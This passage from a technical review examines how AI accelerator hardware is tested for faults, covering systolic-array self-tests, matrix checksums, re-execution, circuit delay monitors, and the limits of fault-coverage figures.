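| 5 (real data) | 5 + 20 = 25 | 011001 | **25 becomes 17** |

All three RunSAFER patterns pass, because the bit worth 8 should be 0 each time. But when the application multiplies 5 by 5, it gets 17 instead of 25. The sparse test would detect this fault if the multiplier received a 2 or a 3, but some multipliers receive only 1 and −1 throughout the test.

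A later tile might put the weight 9 in the same element. The first pattern would then expose the fault, because 9 is 1001 in binary. This helps explain why coverage rises over the first few layers. However, the array may already have produced wrong results for the tile with the weight 5 before the fault is exposed.

Multipliers in real chips arrange these additions differently to save time, so the exact faults that escape will differ. *Yield Loss Reduction and Test of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) describes one widely used design, the Baugh-Wooley multiplier. *Special Session* (2021), a reliability analysis of AI hardware, notes that the multiplier takes up more area than the adder and is therefore more likely to contain a defect, which makes the gap more serious.

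The test may also miss slow circuits. In the example column, the bit worth 4 in the final sum is 1 in the first pattern and 0 in the next two. It never has to change from 0 to 1 between patterns, so the test may miss a transition fault there. *FATE* (2018), a method for predicting timing errors, estimates the delay of a multiply-accumulate unit from its weight, the current and previous inputs, and the partial sums. Three or four fixed vectors cover very few of these combinations.

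*READ* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that most timing errors occurred when the partial sum changed sign from one cycle to the next. RunSAFER's second pattern always causes this sign change, because a number and its complement have opposite signs. The pattern may therefore expose some slow circuits, but neither Vacca and colleagues nor Peltekis and colleagues measured coverage of transition faults.

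Peltekis and colleagues only recorded whether the test vectors exposed each fault. They could check the claim directly by running each tile's real inputs through the simulated faulty array after it had passed the test, and counting how often the results were wrong. They plan to add a few selected random vectors to reach more of the multiplier. Eight extra vectors would raise the time spent on testing from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent for a tile with 256 inputs, and the weights would still limit which faults the test could find.

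### RePAIR: a test mode in the instruction set

*RePAIR* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2025) builds the RunSAFER test into a complete system on an FPGA. An open-source processor controls a 14 by 14 systolic array and can choose between ordinary and testing versions of two instructions, load and multiply. The testing load puts the weights into the array and calculates their expected sums. The testing multiply processes the application's inputs, followed by the three test vectors.

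RePAIR tests after a tile's computation, whereas Peltekis and colleagues test before it. Testing afterward can waste the tile's computation, but if a lasting fault appears during that computation, the test catches it before the system accepts the results.

If a test fails, the array interrupts the processor. The processor discards the instructions in progress, reloads the part of the configuration memory that defines the array, and resumes from the last correct instruction. This reload takes about 14 milliseconds, compared with 13 seconds for the whole chip. Reloading repairs the array if radiation has changed the configuration memory, the main problem RePAIR addresses. It would not repair a worn-out transistor, so a fault that returns after reloading may be physical.

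The programmer decides which multiplications to test. Testing all of them added at most 0.64 per cent to the running time of two small image networks. Testing only the last one in each layer reduced the added time to as little as 0.005 per cent, but after a failure the system had to repeat the whole layer.

Testing only the last tile also weakens the guarantee. If a bit in a weight register is stuck at 1, the last tile may pass the test because it needs a 1 in that position, even though an earlier tile needed a 0 and gave wrong results.

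The 2025 system detected about 94 per cent of 20,000 faults that the researchers introduced one at a time. In a follow-up study, *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (2026), Cora, Vacca and colleagues found a similar rate with two more networks, one for satellite images and one for detecting anomalies in satellite data.

The follow-up also let faults build up in the configuration memory until they had a visible effect. It repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of two networks, two FPGA boards and two ways of choosing which bits to corrupt. In 71 to 76 per cent of the runs, the system detected the problem, reloaded the array and gave the correct result. In 19 to 22 per cent, the system gave a wrong result without detecting the problem. Most of the remaining runs ended with the array no longer responding or with an error that survived the reload.

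These runs were harsher than the single-fault trials because dozens of faults could be present at once. Some faults may also have affected parts of the accelerator that the three vectors do not test, such as the control logic. Still, some wrong results went undetected, so passing the test did not guarantee correct output in this system, even when the test ran after each multiplication.

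## Checks on live computation and monitors of circuit delay

A check on live computation examines the application's own results as the chip produces them. A delay monitor measures how much a circuit has slowed, ideally before any result is wrong. People often call both self-test, but a live check doesn't use inputs chosen for testing, and a delay monitor doesn't check whether results are correct.

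### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced checksum-protected matrix multiplication in 1984. It relies on the fact that there are two ways to calculate the column sums of a matrix product *C* = *AB*. One is to add up the rows of *C*. The other is to add up the rows of *A* and multiply the resulting single row by *B*. If **1** stands for a row of ones, which produces column sums when it multiplies a matrix, then

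**1***C* = **1**(*AB*) = (**1***A*)*B*

The two must agree because the grouping of a matrix multiplication does not affect its result.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its column sums are 62 and 72. The column sums of *A* are 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by *B* gives the same sums as the product, 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72.

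Suppose a systolic array holds *B* as its weights and receives the rows of *A* as inputs. At the bottom of the array's second column, the bit worth 4 is stuck at 1. This turns the 50 into 54 but leaves the 22 unchanged, because 22 already has a 1 in that position. The second column of the product then adds up to 76 instead of 72, which exposes the error.

Row sums work the same way. The row sums of *B* are 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by them gives 41 and 93. With the fault, the second row adds up to 43 + 54 = 97 instead of 93. The column check fails in the second column and the row check fails in the second row, both by 4, so the correct value is 54 − 4 = 50. Checksums can therefore correct a single error without repeating the multiplication.

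A permanent fault can escape the column check if the chip calculates the checksum on the same faulty hardware. The easiest way to multiply (4, 6) by *B* is to send it through the array as a third set of inputs, but the stuck bit then turns the expected 72 into 76 as well, and the check passes. The column check also misses a wrong weight. If the 8 in the array became 12, the second column's sum and its checksum would both be 96. The row check catches both faults, because the weights 11 and 15 sit in an extra column that the faults do not affect.

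A row check adds little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million operations, less than 0.1 per cent as many. The slowdown is larger, partly because the chip also has to move the data for the check. In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) measured an average slowdown of 12 per cent on Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator. They put the overhead of duplicating the computation at more than 200 per cent.

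In large language models, the attention layers combine two matrix multiplications with softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The simple checksum rule does not hold across softmax, so ordinary checksums have to cover each multiplication separately. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, designed a single checksum for the whole layer, including softmax. It adds 5.3 per cent to the accelerator's area and less than 1.9 per cent to its energy use.

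### Rounding, false alarms and missed errors

For integers, the two sums agree exactly unless something has gone wrong, but rounding can make floating-point sums differ even on a fault-free chip. The bfloat16 format, common in AI training, keeps only eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If the correct results in a row are 257 and 261, the chip stores 256 and 260, which add up to 516 instead of the checksum's 518.

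The check must therefore ignore differences below some threshold. If the threshold is too low, it raises false alarms, and if it is too high, it misses real errors. A standard rule bases the threshold on *Ku*, where *K* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the relative rounding error of the format. The rule is valid only if *Ku* is at most 0.01. Khosla (2026) points out in *Calibrating the Checksum* that for sums of 4,096 products, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16. The rule therefore gives no usable threshold for bfloat16 sums of that length.

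Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 error-free multiplications on one NVIDIA T4 GPU. Each multiplication produced 4,096 row checks, about 80 million in all. Khosla fitted a statistical distribution to the largest differences and extrapolated to the threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications.

The next step was to flip single bits in finished products and count how many flips exceeded this threshold. In a floating-point number, the exponent sets the scale and the mantissa holds the digits.

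| Flipped bit | Flips detected |
|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 166 of 200 |
| Lower half of the exponent | 138 of 200 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper mantissa bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

The check detected 76 per cent of the exponent flips, short of the 90 per cent target Khosla had set before collecting data. Flipping two or four of the lowest mantissa bits at once did not improve detection, because the change was still smaller than ordinary rounding error. These percentages do not measure fault coverage, since a real defect may corrupt many results or several bits at once.

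Khosla also found a programming mistake that other checks could easily share. A corrupted exponent can make the difference between the sums infinite or undefined, and a simple "greater than the threshold" comparison can then return false. In one set of trials, this hid 14 out of 100 errors. A check should treat any infinite or undefined difference as an error.

Gao and colleagues calculate a separate threshold for each row from the mean, maximum and minimum of the data. Their check raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each setting. In bfloat16, it caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits but at most 20 per cent of flips in the lowest exponent bit.

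Checking results before rounding improves sensitivity much more. Matrix units usually add bfloat16 products in 32-bit accumulators and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues found that a check before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check after it. This requires changing the multiplication program so that the check can read the accumulators.

### Checksums on defective machines

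Bit flips only simulate real defects. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead used 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They trained a language model on each machine in 32-bit arithmetic and added checksums to every linear layer. The checksums raised frequent alarms on only one machine and few or none on the other 14. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues think most of the errors were too small, relative to the numbers in the matrices, to be distinguished from rounding error.

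The result may understate what checksums can do. Some of the defects may have caused few errors in 32-bit arithmetic. In a separate bfloat16 experiment, three of the machines produced no errors, and the machine that set off the checksums produced only a brief burst. The threshold was also loose. Gao and colleagues say worst-case thresholds like this one can be 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual rounding error. A tighter threshold might catch more, but neither they nor Khosla tested their tighter thresholds on defective chips.

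Whether small missed errors matter depends on the purpose of the check. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of language models, found that checksums on selected layers could prevent most of the accuracy loss from faults with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer. But an owner looking for defective chips can learn as much from a small error as from a large one. Checksums are therefore better suited to protecting results than to finding every defect.

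Checksums also test little of the control logic. If the chip skips a multiplication and leaves a consistent older result in memory, the sums may still agree. In *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models*, Tanaka, Uezono and colleagues (2025) add small circuits that check the order of events, for example that a load comes before a calculation and the calculation before a write. In simulations of four designs, including a convolution accelerator, these circuits quickly detected 48 to 100 per cent of the failures caused by control errors. They increased the area of most designs by about 10 per cent or less. The simulated errors were one-off bit flips, so the results do not show how well the circuits detect wear-out.

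### Repeating a computation

Re-execution means running the same computation again and comparing the results. It works for any operation, not just matrix multiplication. If both runs add the numbers in the same order, their results should match in every bit, so the comparison needs no threshold for rounding error. Ma and colleagues confirmed this on 15 healthy machines using a compiler that fixed the order of operations.

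Repeating a computation on a defective unit may not reveal the error, because the unit may make the same mistake twice. In the example array, the stuck bit turns 50 into 54 on every run. Repeating the computation on a second chip would expose the error but use twice as much hardware.

Mitra and colleagues reply that repeated errors are not a major concern in complex chips, because the chip's internal state differs between the two runs. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Google's servers. They call an error consistent if an instruction with the same inputs always gives the same wrong result, and inconsistent if the result can vary. Their tool inserts a copy of each arithmetic instruction into a program and compares the two results.

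They also simulated a small processor to show how even a stuck signal can cause an inconsistent error. The signal indicates whether a number is ready for use, and the fault fixes it at "ready". The first multiplication starts before its number has arrived and uses zero instead. The number has arrived by the time the copy runs, so the copy gives the correct product.

In the main experiment, they ran such programs on more than 3,000 servers that Google had withdrawn because it suspected a defect. With one set of test programs, the instruction checks found 89 defective servers, and the programs' own checks of their final outputs found 64. On 14 servers studied in more detail, the two copies gave different wrong results in 24 per cent of detections. This is good evidence that repetition can detect a fault even when both copies use the faulty part.

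Deliberately varying how the tool runs the copies helped detect some defects. The tool can run several other instructions before the copy, and one server failed only when eight originals ran in a row before their copies. The tool can also empty the processor's caches between two reads so that the second has to fetch the data from main memory. One defect appeared only in a read that followed such a flush.

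Programs with a comparison after every arithmetic instruction took 2.2 times as long on average, and comparing after every eighth instruction reduced this to 1.6 times. The cache flushes made programs about 42 times slower. The instruction checks also missed six servers that the programs' own checks had found, possibly because those servers' errors were consistent.

All of these servers used general-purpose processors. A systolic array has a simpler, more regular flow of data, so repeating the same tile in the same position probably changes less of its internal state. Moving the work to different elements varies that state more reliably.

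In the example, the software could swap the columns of *B* for the second run and swap the results back afterward. The stuck bit is still in the array's second column, but that column now computes the first column of the product.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct product | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| First run | 19, 22 | 43, **54** |
| Second run, after swapping back | **23**, 22 | **47**, 50 |

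The two runs give different results in three of the four positions, although both used the defective array. Ironwood's replay unit also moves repeated operations to different lanes. The swap would not expose a fault that affects every column equally, such as a wrong input sent to all of them.

Re-execution can also limit the damage during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious updates to a model and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. The method reduced the harm from simulated intermittent faults during the training of language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. If a fault corrupted the repeated step in the same way, the step would have to run on different hardware.

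### Checking only a sample of the work

A system that must never use a wrong result has to check all its work, but one detected error may be enough to identify a defective chip. Mitra and colleagues therefore suggest sampled checking, which runs the checks only some of the time. Sampling suits lasting defects because they keep producing errors, so a later sample can catch a defect that an earlier one missed. But checking 1 per cent of the work would miss about 99 per cent of transient errors.

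The disadvantage is the delay before detection. If a chip produces *r* detectable errors per hour and the system checks a share *f* of its running time, the average wait for the first detection is

1 / (*r* × *f*)

Google checked 1 per cent of the running time of thousands of training jobs and found that the median defective accelerator produced one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checked time. The table assumes a chip with this error rate whose errors occur independently.

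| Share of running time checked | Average wait for a detection | Average number of errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 years | 100 |
| 10% | 15 months | 10 |
| 100% | 45 days | 1 |

When 1 per cent of the computation is checked, the average wait to detect a faulty chip is probably longer than the chip's time in service. This rate is enough to measure how often errors occur across many chips, but it finds an individual faulty chip quickly only if that chip fails much more often than the median. Using otherwise idle hardware, as Ironwood's replay unit does, reduces the overhead of checking a larger share.

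Real errors may also come in bursts. On two of Ma and colleagues' machines, errors were most frequent in the first few training steps, perhaps because starting the job put a heavier load on the system. An operator could check more of the work at the start of a job and spread the remaining checks over the rest of the run.

### Monitors of circuit delay

Unlike a live check, a delay monitor can detect ageing before it causes an error. Ageing is slow, so the monitor needs to run only occasionally.

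A ring oscillator is the simplest such monitor. It consists of an odd number of inverters in a loop, each of which outputs the opposite of its input. A signal comes back inverted after each trip around the loop, so the loop keeps switching between 0 and 1. A full oscillation takes two trips. With 51 inverters that each take 10 picoseconds (ps), this is 2 × 51 × 10 = 1,020 ps, and a counter records 10,000 oscillations in 10.2 microseconds. As the inverters age, the count over the same interval falls.

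To set a warning threshold, the designer needs to know how much delay the real circuit can tolerate. In the ageing example from the second section, the slowest path takes 88 per cent of the clock period when new. The designer might want a warning when it reaches 94 per cent. If the ring slows in proportion to the path, its count at that point will be 10,000 × 88 / 94, or about 9,360.

A replica path is a copy of one of the circuit's slowest paths, with the same kinds of gates and similar wires. The monitor sends a change from 0 to 1 into the copy at one clock tick and checks whether it has reached the end by the next. The copy has an added delay of 6 per cent of the clock period, so it fails this check before the real path becomes too slow for the clock. A replica resembles the real path more closely than a ring does, but it may carry different data and so age differently.

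An in-path monitor measures the real path. It adds a second flip-flop beside the one that stores the path's result, and works as follows:

1. The signal goes directly to the main flip-flop and through a short delay to the second one.
2. Both flip-flops store what they receive at the same clock tick.
3. If the signal arrives early enough, both store the new value.
4. If it arrives just before the tick, the main flip-flop stores the new value, but the delayed copy is late and the second flip-flop stores the old one.
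5. A small circuit detects the difference and gives a warning, while the main result is still correct.

The table applies both kinds of monitor to the ageing example at 800 millivolts, with a clock period of 1,000 ps and an in-path delay of 60 ps.

| Age | Slowest path | Delayed copy | Ring count | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 880 ps | 940 ps | 10,000 | No |
| 1 year | 932 ps | 992 ps | 9,440 | No |
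| 3 years | 950 ps | **1,010 ps** | **9,260** | Yes |
| 10 years | 978 ps | **1,038 ps** | **9,000** | Yes |

The chip still computes correctly after ten years at this voltage, so the owner has time to slow the clock or raise the voltage. But if it switches to 600 millivolts, it fails after three years. The count from a ring measured at that lower voltage would drop to about 9,060 after one year and trigger the warning in time. The monitor should therefore run at the lowest voltage the chip uses. Temperature also changes the count, so readings are comparable only if the temperature is similar or the software corrects for it.

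None of these monitors gives useful warning of sudden damage. If a voltage spike breaks a wire in a multiplier, a ring oscillator elsewhere on the chip will keep running at its usual speed. An in-path monitor may also fail to detect the break, because both of its flip-flops receive the same stuck value.

Gradual damage can also go undetected. The ring and the replica rely on similar circuits ageing alike, but Bernstein's three neighbouring circuits aged differently. An in-path monitor doesn't depend on this assumption, but it covers only the paths where designers have placed one, and it can warn only when the signal changes. A latent defect on an unmonitored path could cause errors while every monitor on the chip showed normal ageing.

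### Finding parts that have become slow

Part of a chip can also become slow while still giving correct results, which engineers call a fail-slow failure. For example, a core may lower its clock speed because it is too hot, or a link between cores may lose bandwidth. In contrast, a path that is too slow for its clock produces wrong results at the normal speed.

Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SLOTH*, propose a way to find such parts in accelerators with many cores. The difficulty is that one slow core makes others wait for its results, so they seem slow as well. SLOTH deals with this in four steps:

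1. The compiler inserts timing probes between the operations of the neural network, such as a convolution and the pooling step after it.
2. Each core compresses its timing records by grouping similar operations. Uncompressed records for one test network would take up about 2 megabytes per second, far more than the 64 kilobytes of memory in a typical core.
3. The software compares the speed of cores that do equal amounts of work and estimates the speed of each link from the transfers that passed through it.
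4. It combines these estimates with a map of which cores and links depend on one another, and ranks the likely causes of the slowdown.

In simulations of seven workloads, SLOTH had an accuracy of 70 to 87 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 to 26 per cent. The probes increased running time by at most 10 per cent. With so many false positives, the ranking is more useful for deciding which parts to test next than for switching them off automatically.

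Most of the simulated faults made a core or link ten times slower. On one network, Wu and colleagues also tried slowdowns of five and two times, and accuracy stayed above 81 per cent. They cite an estimate that ageing lengthens circuit delays by 10 to 40 per cent, so a core that slowed its clock to compensate would take at most 1.4 times as long, a milder slowdown than any they tested. SLOTH may therefore find a severely throttled core, but it has not yet been shown to detect ordinary ageing.

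## What fault coverage counts and what it misses

Fault coverage is the share of faults on a chosen list that a test detects. The figures in the earlier sections range from about 80 per cent to more than 99 per cent, but they are based on different lists. Changing the list can change the coverage of the same test by 20 percentage points or more.

### One test, four coverage figures

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 modelled stuck-at faults, and a functional test detects 760 of them. Of the 1,000 faults, 200 cannot be exposed by any program, for example because they affect signals that only the factory test uses. Of the other 800 faults, 500 can change at least one number that the deployed network computes, and 300 are in circuits the network does not use, such as those for another number format. Of the 500 faults that can change a number, 40 reduce the network's accuracy by more than the owner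 will accept.

| List of faults | Faults listed | Detected | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All modelled faults | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 76% |
| Detectable by some program | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Affecting the deployed network | 500 | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| Doing material harm | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Every row uses the same test. Each fault list is a subset of the one above it, so the number of missed faults cannot rise from one row to the next, but the coverage percentage can rise or fall.

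The first two lists depend only on the hardware and on how software can use it. The third also depends on the network, and the fourth on how much accuracy loss the owner considers harmful. If the owner tolerated less loss, more than 40 faults would count as harmful, even with no change to the chip.

The choice of which faults to count can have a larger effect in practice. In GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues, one program reached 1,507 of 6,925 fault locations. If it had exposed 1,400 of the faults at those locations, its coverage would have been 93 per cent of the faults it reached but only 20 per cent of the whole sample.

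### The argument for testing only harmful faults

Some researchers argue that a self-test for a neural network accelerator needs to find only the faults that do material harm. The argument has five premises:

1. The purpose of the test is to keep the application from giving bad results.
2. Neural networks give acceptable results despite many hardware faults.
3. Engineers can work out in advance which faults are harmless.
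4. Those faults stay harmless for as long as the test is in use.
5. Looking for harmless faults has a cost, such as longer tests, more stored patterns and the loss of chips that could have stayed in service.

If all five hold, the test should leave out the harmless faults.

The premise about purpose fits a data centre less well than a camera that runs one network. A data centre's operator also wants to know whether a chip is deteriorating, and a latent defect may cause small errors before large ones. The savings matter for a test that takes minutes, but the NVDLA tests take less than 20 milliseconds in total. The other three premises depend on how networks behave on faulty hardware.

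### Which faults a small network tolerates

In *Functional Criticality Analysis of Structural Faults in AI Accelerators*, Chaudhuri, Talukdar and colleagues at Duke University and Intel call a fault functionally critical if it lowers the network's accuracy below a chosen threshold, and benign otherwise.

One study simulated a 128 by 128 systolic array running a version of LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It fixed one wire at a time at 0 or 1 in the buses of a processing element, which carry the multiplier's two inputs, its output and the partial sum from the element above. Without a fault, the 32-bit version classified 99 of 100 test images correctly. A fault counted as critical if it brought accuracy below 95 per cent.

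More than 93 per cent of the faults were benign. These averages for 85 of the 32-bit elements show that the critical faults were concentrated in two buses.

| Location of the stuck bit | Critical when stuck at 0 | Critical when stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier inputs | 0% | Less than 0.1% |
| Multiplier output | 2.1% | 15.1% |
| Incoming partial sum | 11.1% | 24.4% |

Errors at the multiplier's inputs did little harm because the network's weights are much smaller than 1, which keeps the wrong products small. The incoming partial sum includes the products from every element above, so an error there can spoil the whole column's result.

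The bit's position within the number matters even more. In 32-bit floating-point format, a fault that sets the top exponent bit to 1 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while a fault in the lowest mantissa bit changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006. Nearly all the critical faults were in exponent or sign bits.

Faults inside the adder and multiplier are much harder to classify. Simulating 100 gates took 58 hours, even with 45 parallel processes. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore fixed whole groups of gate outputs at 0 and then at 1. If the network tolerated both, they marked every gate in the group as benign, along with any gate whose errors could reach only that group. This method quickly classified more than 60 per cent of the adder's gates as benign.

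The paper offers a proof that a group of wires that passes both trials is safe when fixed at any mixture of 0s and 1s, but it considers each wire separately. Suppose two wires always carry the same value, and a circuit raises an alarm if they differ. Fixing both at 0 or both at 1 does no harm, but fixing one at 0 and the other at 1 sets off the alarm. The shortcut is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but it can pass a group that isn't safe.

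For the remaining gates, one neural network predicts which faults are critical and a second tries to catch the first one's mistakes. Together they classify 100 gates in about a tenth of a second. The most serious mistake is labelling as benign a fault that lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. On average, this happened to 3 per cent of the critical faults in the 32-bit adder and 0.4 per cent of those in a complete 16-bit element. The paper's headline figure of less than 1 per cent therefore does not hold for the 32-bit circuits.

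The 20-point limit comes from a calculation about self-driving cars. If a car classifies an object by a vote over 70 to 150 camera frames, an accuracy of about 80 per cent per frame makes the vote almost certain to be right. But this assumes that errors in different frames are independent. A permanent fault may make the car misread the same road sign in the same way in every frame, and a vote would not correct that.

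### Permanent faults in language-model training

Training could be more vulnerable than inference because an error can change the weights, which later steps build on. Tyagi and colleagues studied this in LLM-PRISM, using 7,664 complete training runs.

Researchers simulated the H100 GPU's circuits and recorded more than 6,000 error signatures, each describing which values a fault corrupts, which bits change and by how much. They kept only errors that the GPU's own protection would miss. They then trained two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The training ran on 16 real H100s while software reproduced these errors on one of them.

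Each run had a fixed error rate, ranging from errors in one training step in 1,000 to errors in every step. The low rates represent intermittent faults. Tyagi and colleagues judged the finished model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. Perplexity varied by up to 1 per cent between fault-free runs, so only larger differences counted as a change. The table shows the results for the smaller model in three number formats.

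| Number format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Training crashed or diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because the FP8 runs that didn't crash stayed close to normal. But FP8 also had the most crashes, so an operator who mainly wants jobs to finish would reverse the ranking. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the narrow range of values that low-precision formats can hold. This doesn't explain why bfloat16 crashed more often than FP16, which has a narrower range.

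The percentages also depend on the mix of error rates tested, so they are not the probability that a real defect is harmless. Errors in up to 1 per cent of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, and harm appeared at 5 per cent and above. When an FP16 fault was active in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, against a normal 28.54. But of those runs that finished, the worst 5 per cent had perplexities of at least 192.

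The harm also depended on which calculation the fault affected. A training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes gradients that show how to adjust the weights. At high error rates, faults in the forward outputs, or in the gradients passed back from layer to layer, crashed about 60 per cent of runs. Faults in the weight gradients did little harm. The 16 GPUs average their weight gradients before updating the model, which reduces one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Faults that started early in training did more damage than later ones.

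### What checks for NaN and infinity miss

Training software commonly checks whether the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, has become infinite or "not a number" (NaN). If it has, the software skips that update and scales down later calculations to avoid another overflow. In LLM-PRISM, this check turned many FP16 crashes into brief spikes from which training recovered.

The check misses wrong numbers of ordinary size. Tyagi and colleagues found two kinds of failure that produced no NaN. In one, the loss settled above its normal level. In the other, the loss curve looked normal while the weights drifted steadily away from those of a fault-free run. Even with the check on, some FP16 runs finished with far worse perplexity than normal.

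A model could be damaged and still have nearly normal perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues gave some of the larger models two language tests that involved choosing missing words or working out what a pronoun refers to. Models from runs with recovered spikes or hidden drift had nearly normal perplexity but scored lower than the fault-free model. A list of harmful faults based on perplexity would have left out the faults that caused these lower scores.

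### Does a harmless fault stay harmless?

In the Duke study, a fault that was benign in one processing element was usually benign in others. The trained classifiers also worked on a different set of 100 images of digits. But Chaudhuri and colleagues say that whether a fault is critical depends on the network, the data and how the software maps the network onto the array. They expect the classifiers to need further adaptation for other kinds of images.

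LLM-PRISM also gives little reason to expect the labels to carry over. Changing only the number format changed how often faults caused a crash and how often they degraded the model without one. Model size was also compared, using two models that are tiny by current standards. In FP16, perplexity changed in 13.8 per cent of runs with the larger model and 11.0 per cent with the smaller one.

Suppose the owner of the invented circuit shortens the test to target only the 40 harmful faults, and it still detects 38 of them. The owner then switches to a new network, for which 60 faults are harmful, only 30 of them among the original 40. The short test detects 29 of those 30 and, by luck, 13 of the 30 new ones. Its coverage of harmful faults has fallen from 95 to 70 per cent, although neither the chip nor the test has changed.

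Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest keeping a catalogue of critical faults for each use and testing for every fault in any of the catalogues. This works for a device with a few fixed networks, if every software update comes with a new catalogue. In a data centre, the combined catalogue would keep growing as customers brought new models and would always lag behind them. The list of faults that at least one program can detect is a safer target for a data centre.

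### Modelled faults and real defects

All four lists in the example start from modelled faults, so none includes a defect that behaves differently from the model. Nigh, Purdy and colleagues examined 989 failures of a 14 nm test chip in *Faulty Function Extraction for Defective Circuits* (2024). The test patterns covered 98.3 per cent of the chip's stuck-at faults, but when the researchers compared each failure with simulations, 99.4 per cent of the failures did not behave exactly like a stuck-at fault. A more detailed model, which represents defects inside individual logic gates, did not match 95.7 per cent of the failures.

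Nigh and colleagues also collected older figures for the share of defects that stuck-at tests detected but the stuck-at model did not describe. The share was 20 per cent in a 1990 study, 63 per cent in 2001 and 80 per cent in 2008, but the studies used different chips and methods. The result also depends on the criterion for a match. Li, Nigh and colleagues, in *PEPR* (2022), analysed 32,723 failures from the same 14 nm design. The stuck-at model matched 18.7 per cent of them if one suspected location had to fit, and 4.8 per cent if every suspected location had to fit.

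A stuck-at test can still detect other kinds of defect by accident. In the two-by-two array, the top-right element multiplies its input by 2, and the example fault holds the bit worth 4 at 1. Suppose the real defect is instead a short circuit that makes this bit 1 only when the neighbouring bit, worth 8, is 1.

| Input to the element | Correct sum | With the bit worth 4 stuck at 1 | With the short circuit |
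|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 (1010) | 14 (1110) | 14 (1110) |
| 1 | 2 (0010) | 6 (0110) | 2 (0010) |

Both inputs detect the stuck-at fault, so they contribute equally to its coverage. Only input 5 also detects the short circuit, but this does not raise the coverage figure. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that the fault models cannot explain more than 90 per cent of detections of timing-independent defects.

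Detecting each modelled fault several times with different patterns gives a test more chances to catch unmodelled defects. McCluskey and Tseng (2000) found such tests particularly effective on real defective chips.

The data from the 14 nm chip include only failures that a test had detected. They therefore don't show how many defects escaped, although they do show that detection often depends on luck.

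Tung and colleagues defend using the stuck-at model to study what wrong results look like. They argue that most local defects send errors along the same paths through the circuit, so the errors look similar at the output. The model is also one of the few that commercial simulators can handle at this scale. These are reasonable grounds for using it to study error patterns, but they do not show that a test with 99 per cent stuck-at coverage finds 99 per cent of defects.

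### Voltage, frequency and temperature

A coverage figure normally doesn't include the test conditions, although intermittent faults depend on them. For the aged chip in the second section, the same test patterns would give opposite pass/fail results at 800 and 600 millivolts.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five voltages, five frequencies and four temperatures already require 100 runs of the whole test. The test patterns may also have to change, because the slowest path through a logic gate at one voltage may not be the slowest at another. Mitra and colleagues say that today's pattern-generation software rarely takes this fully into account.

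If a test runs while the rest of the chip is working, the two can also disturb each other. Activity elsewhere may change the voltage at the circuit under test, and the test may change the voltage at circuits running an application.

Testing a chip outside its normal operating conditions can reveal weak spots early. McCluskey and Tseng report results from tests at very low voltage, which can find defects that do not yet disturb normal operation but later cause early-life failures. But extreme conditions can also make a sound chip fail.

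### Testing every small region exhaustively

Trying every possible input will expose any defect that can affect a circuit's output, provided the circuit has no memory and the defect does not depend on timing. This method needs no fault model, but it takes too long for a large circuit. A block with 64 input bits has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second.

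Pseudo-exhaustive physically-aware region testing (PEPR) applies the idea to small pieces of the chip. It assumes that a defect directly affects only things close to it. The method has four steps:

1. Software slides a small box across the chip's layout. In the 14 nm study, the box was 125 nm wide and long and three wiring layers high, and it moved 50 nm at a time, so neighbouring boxes overlapped.
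2. The software lists the wires and gates in each box and discards any box whose contents all lie in another. This reduced 12 billion boxes to 1.3 billion.
3. It works out which wires are the inputs and outputs of the small circuit in each box.
4. For every combination of input values, it looks for a scan pattern that produces this combination and carries each output to a point where the test can read it.

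In the earlier example, the wires for the bits worth 8 and 4 would lie in the same box, so the test would have to try all four combinations of their values where possible. One of those combinations, with a 1 on one wire and a 0 on the other, exposes the short circuit, so the test would no longer depend on chance to find the defect.

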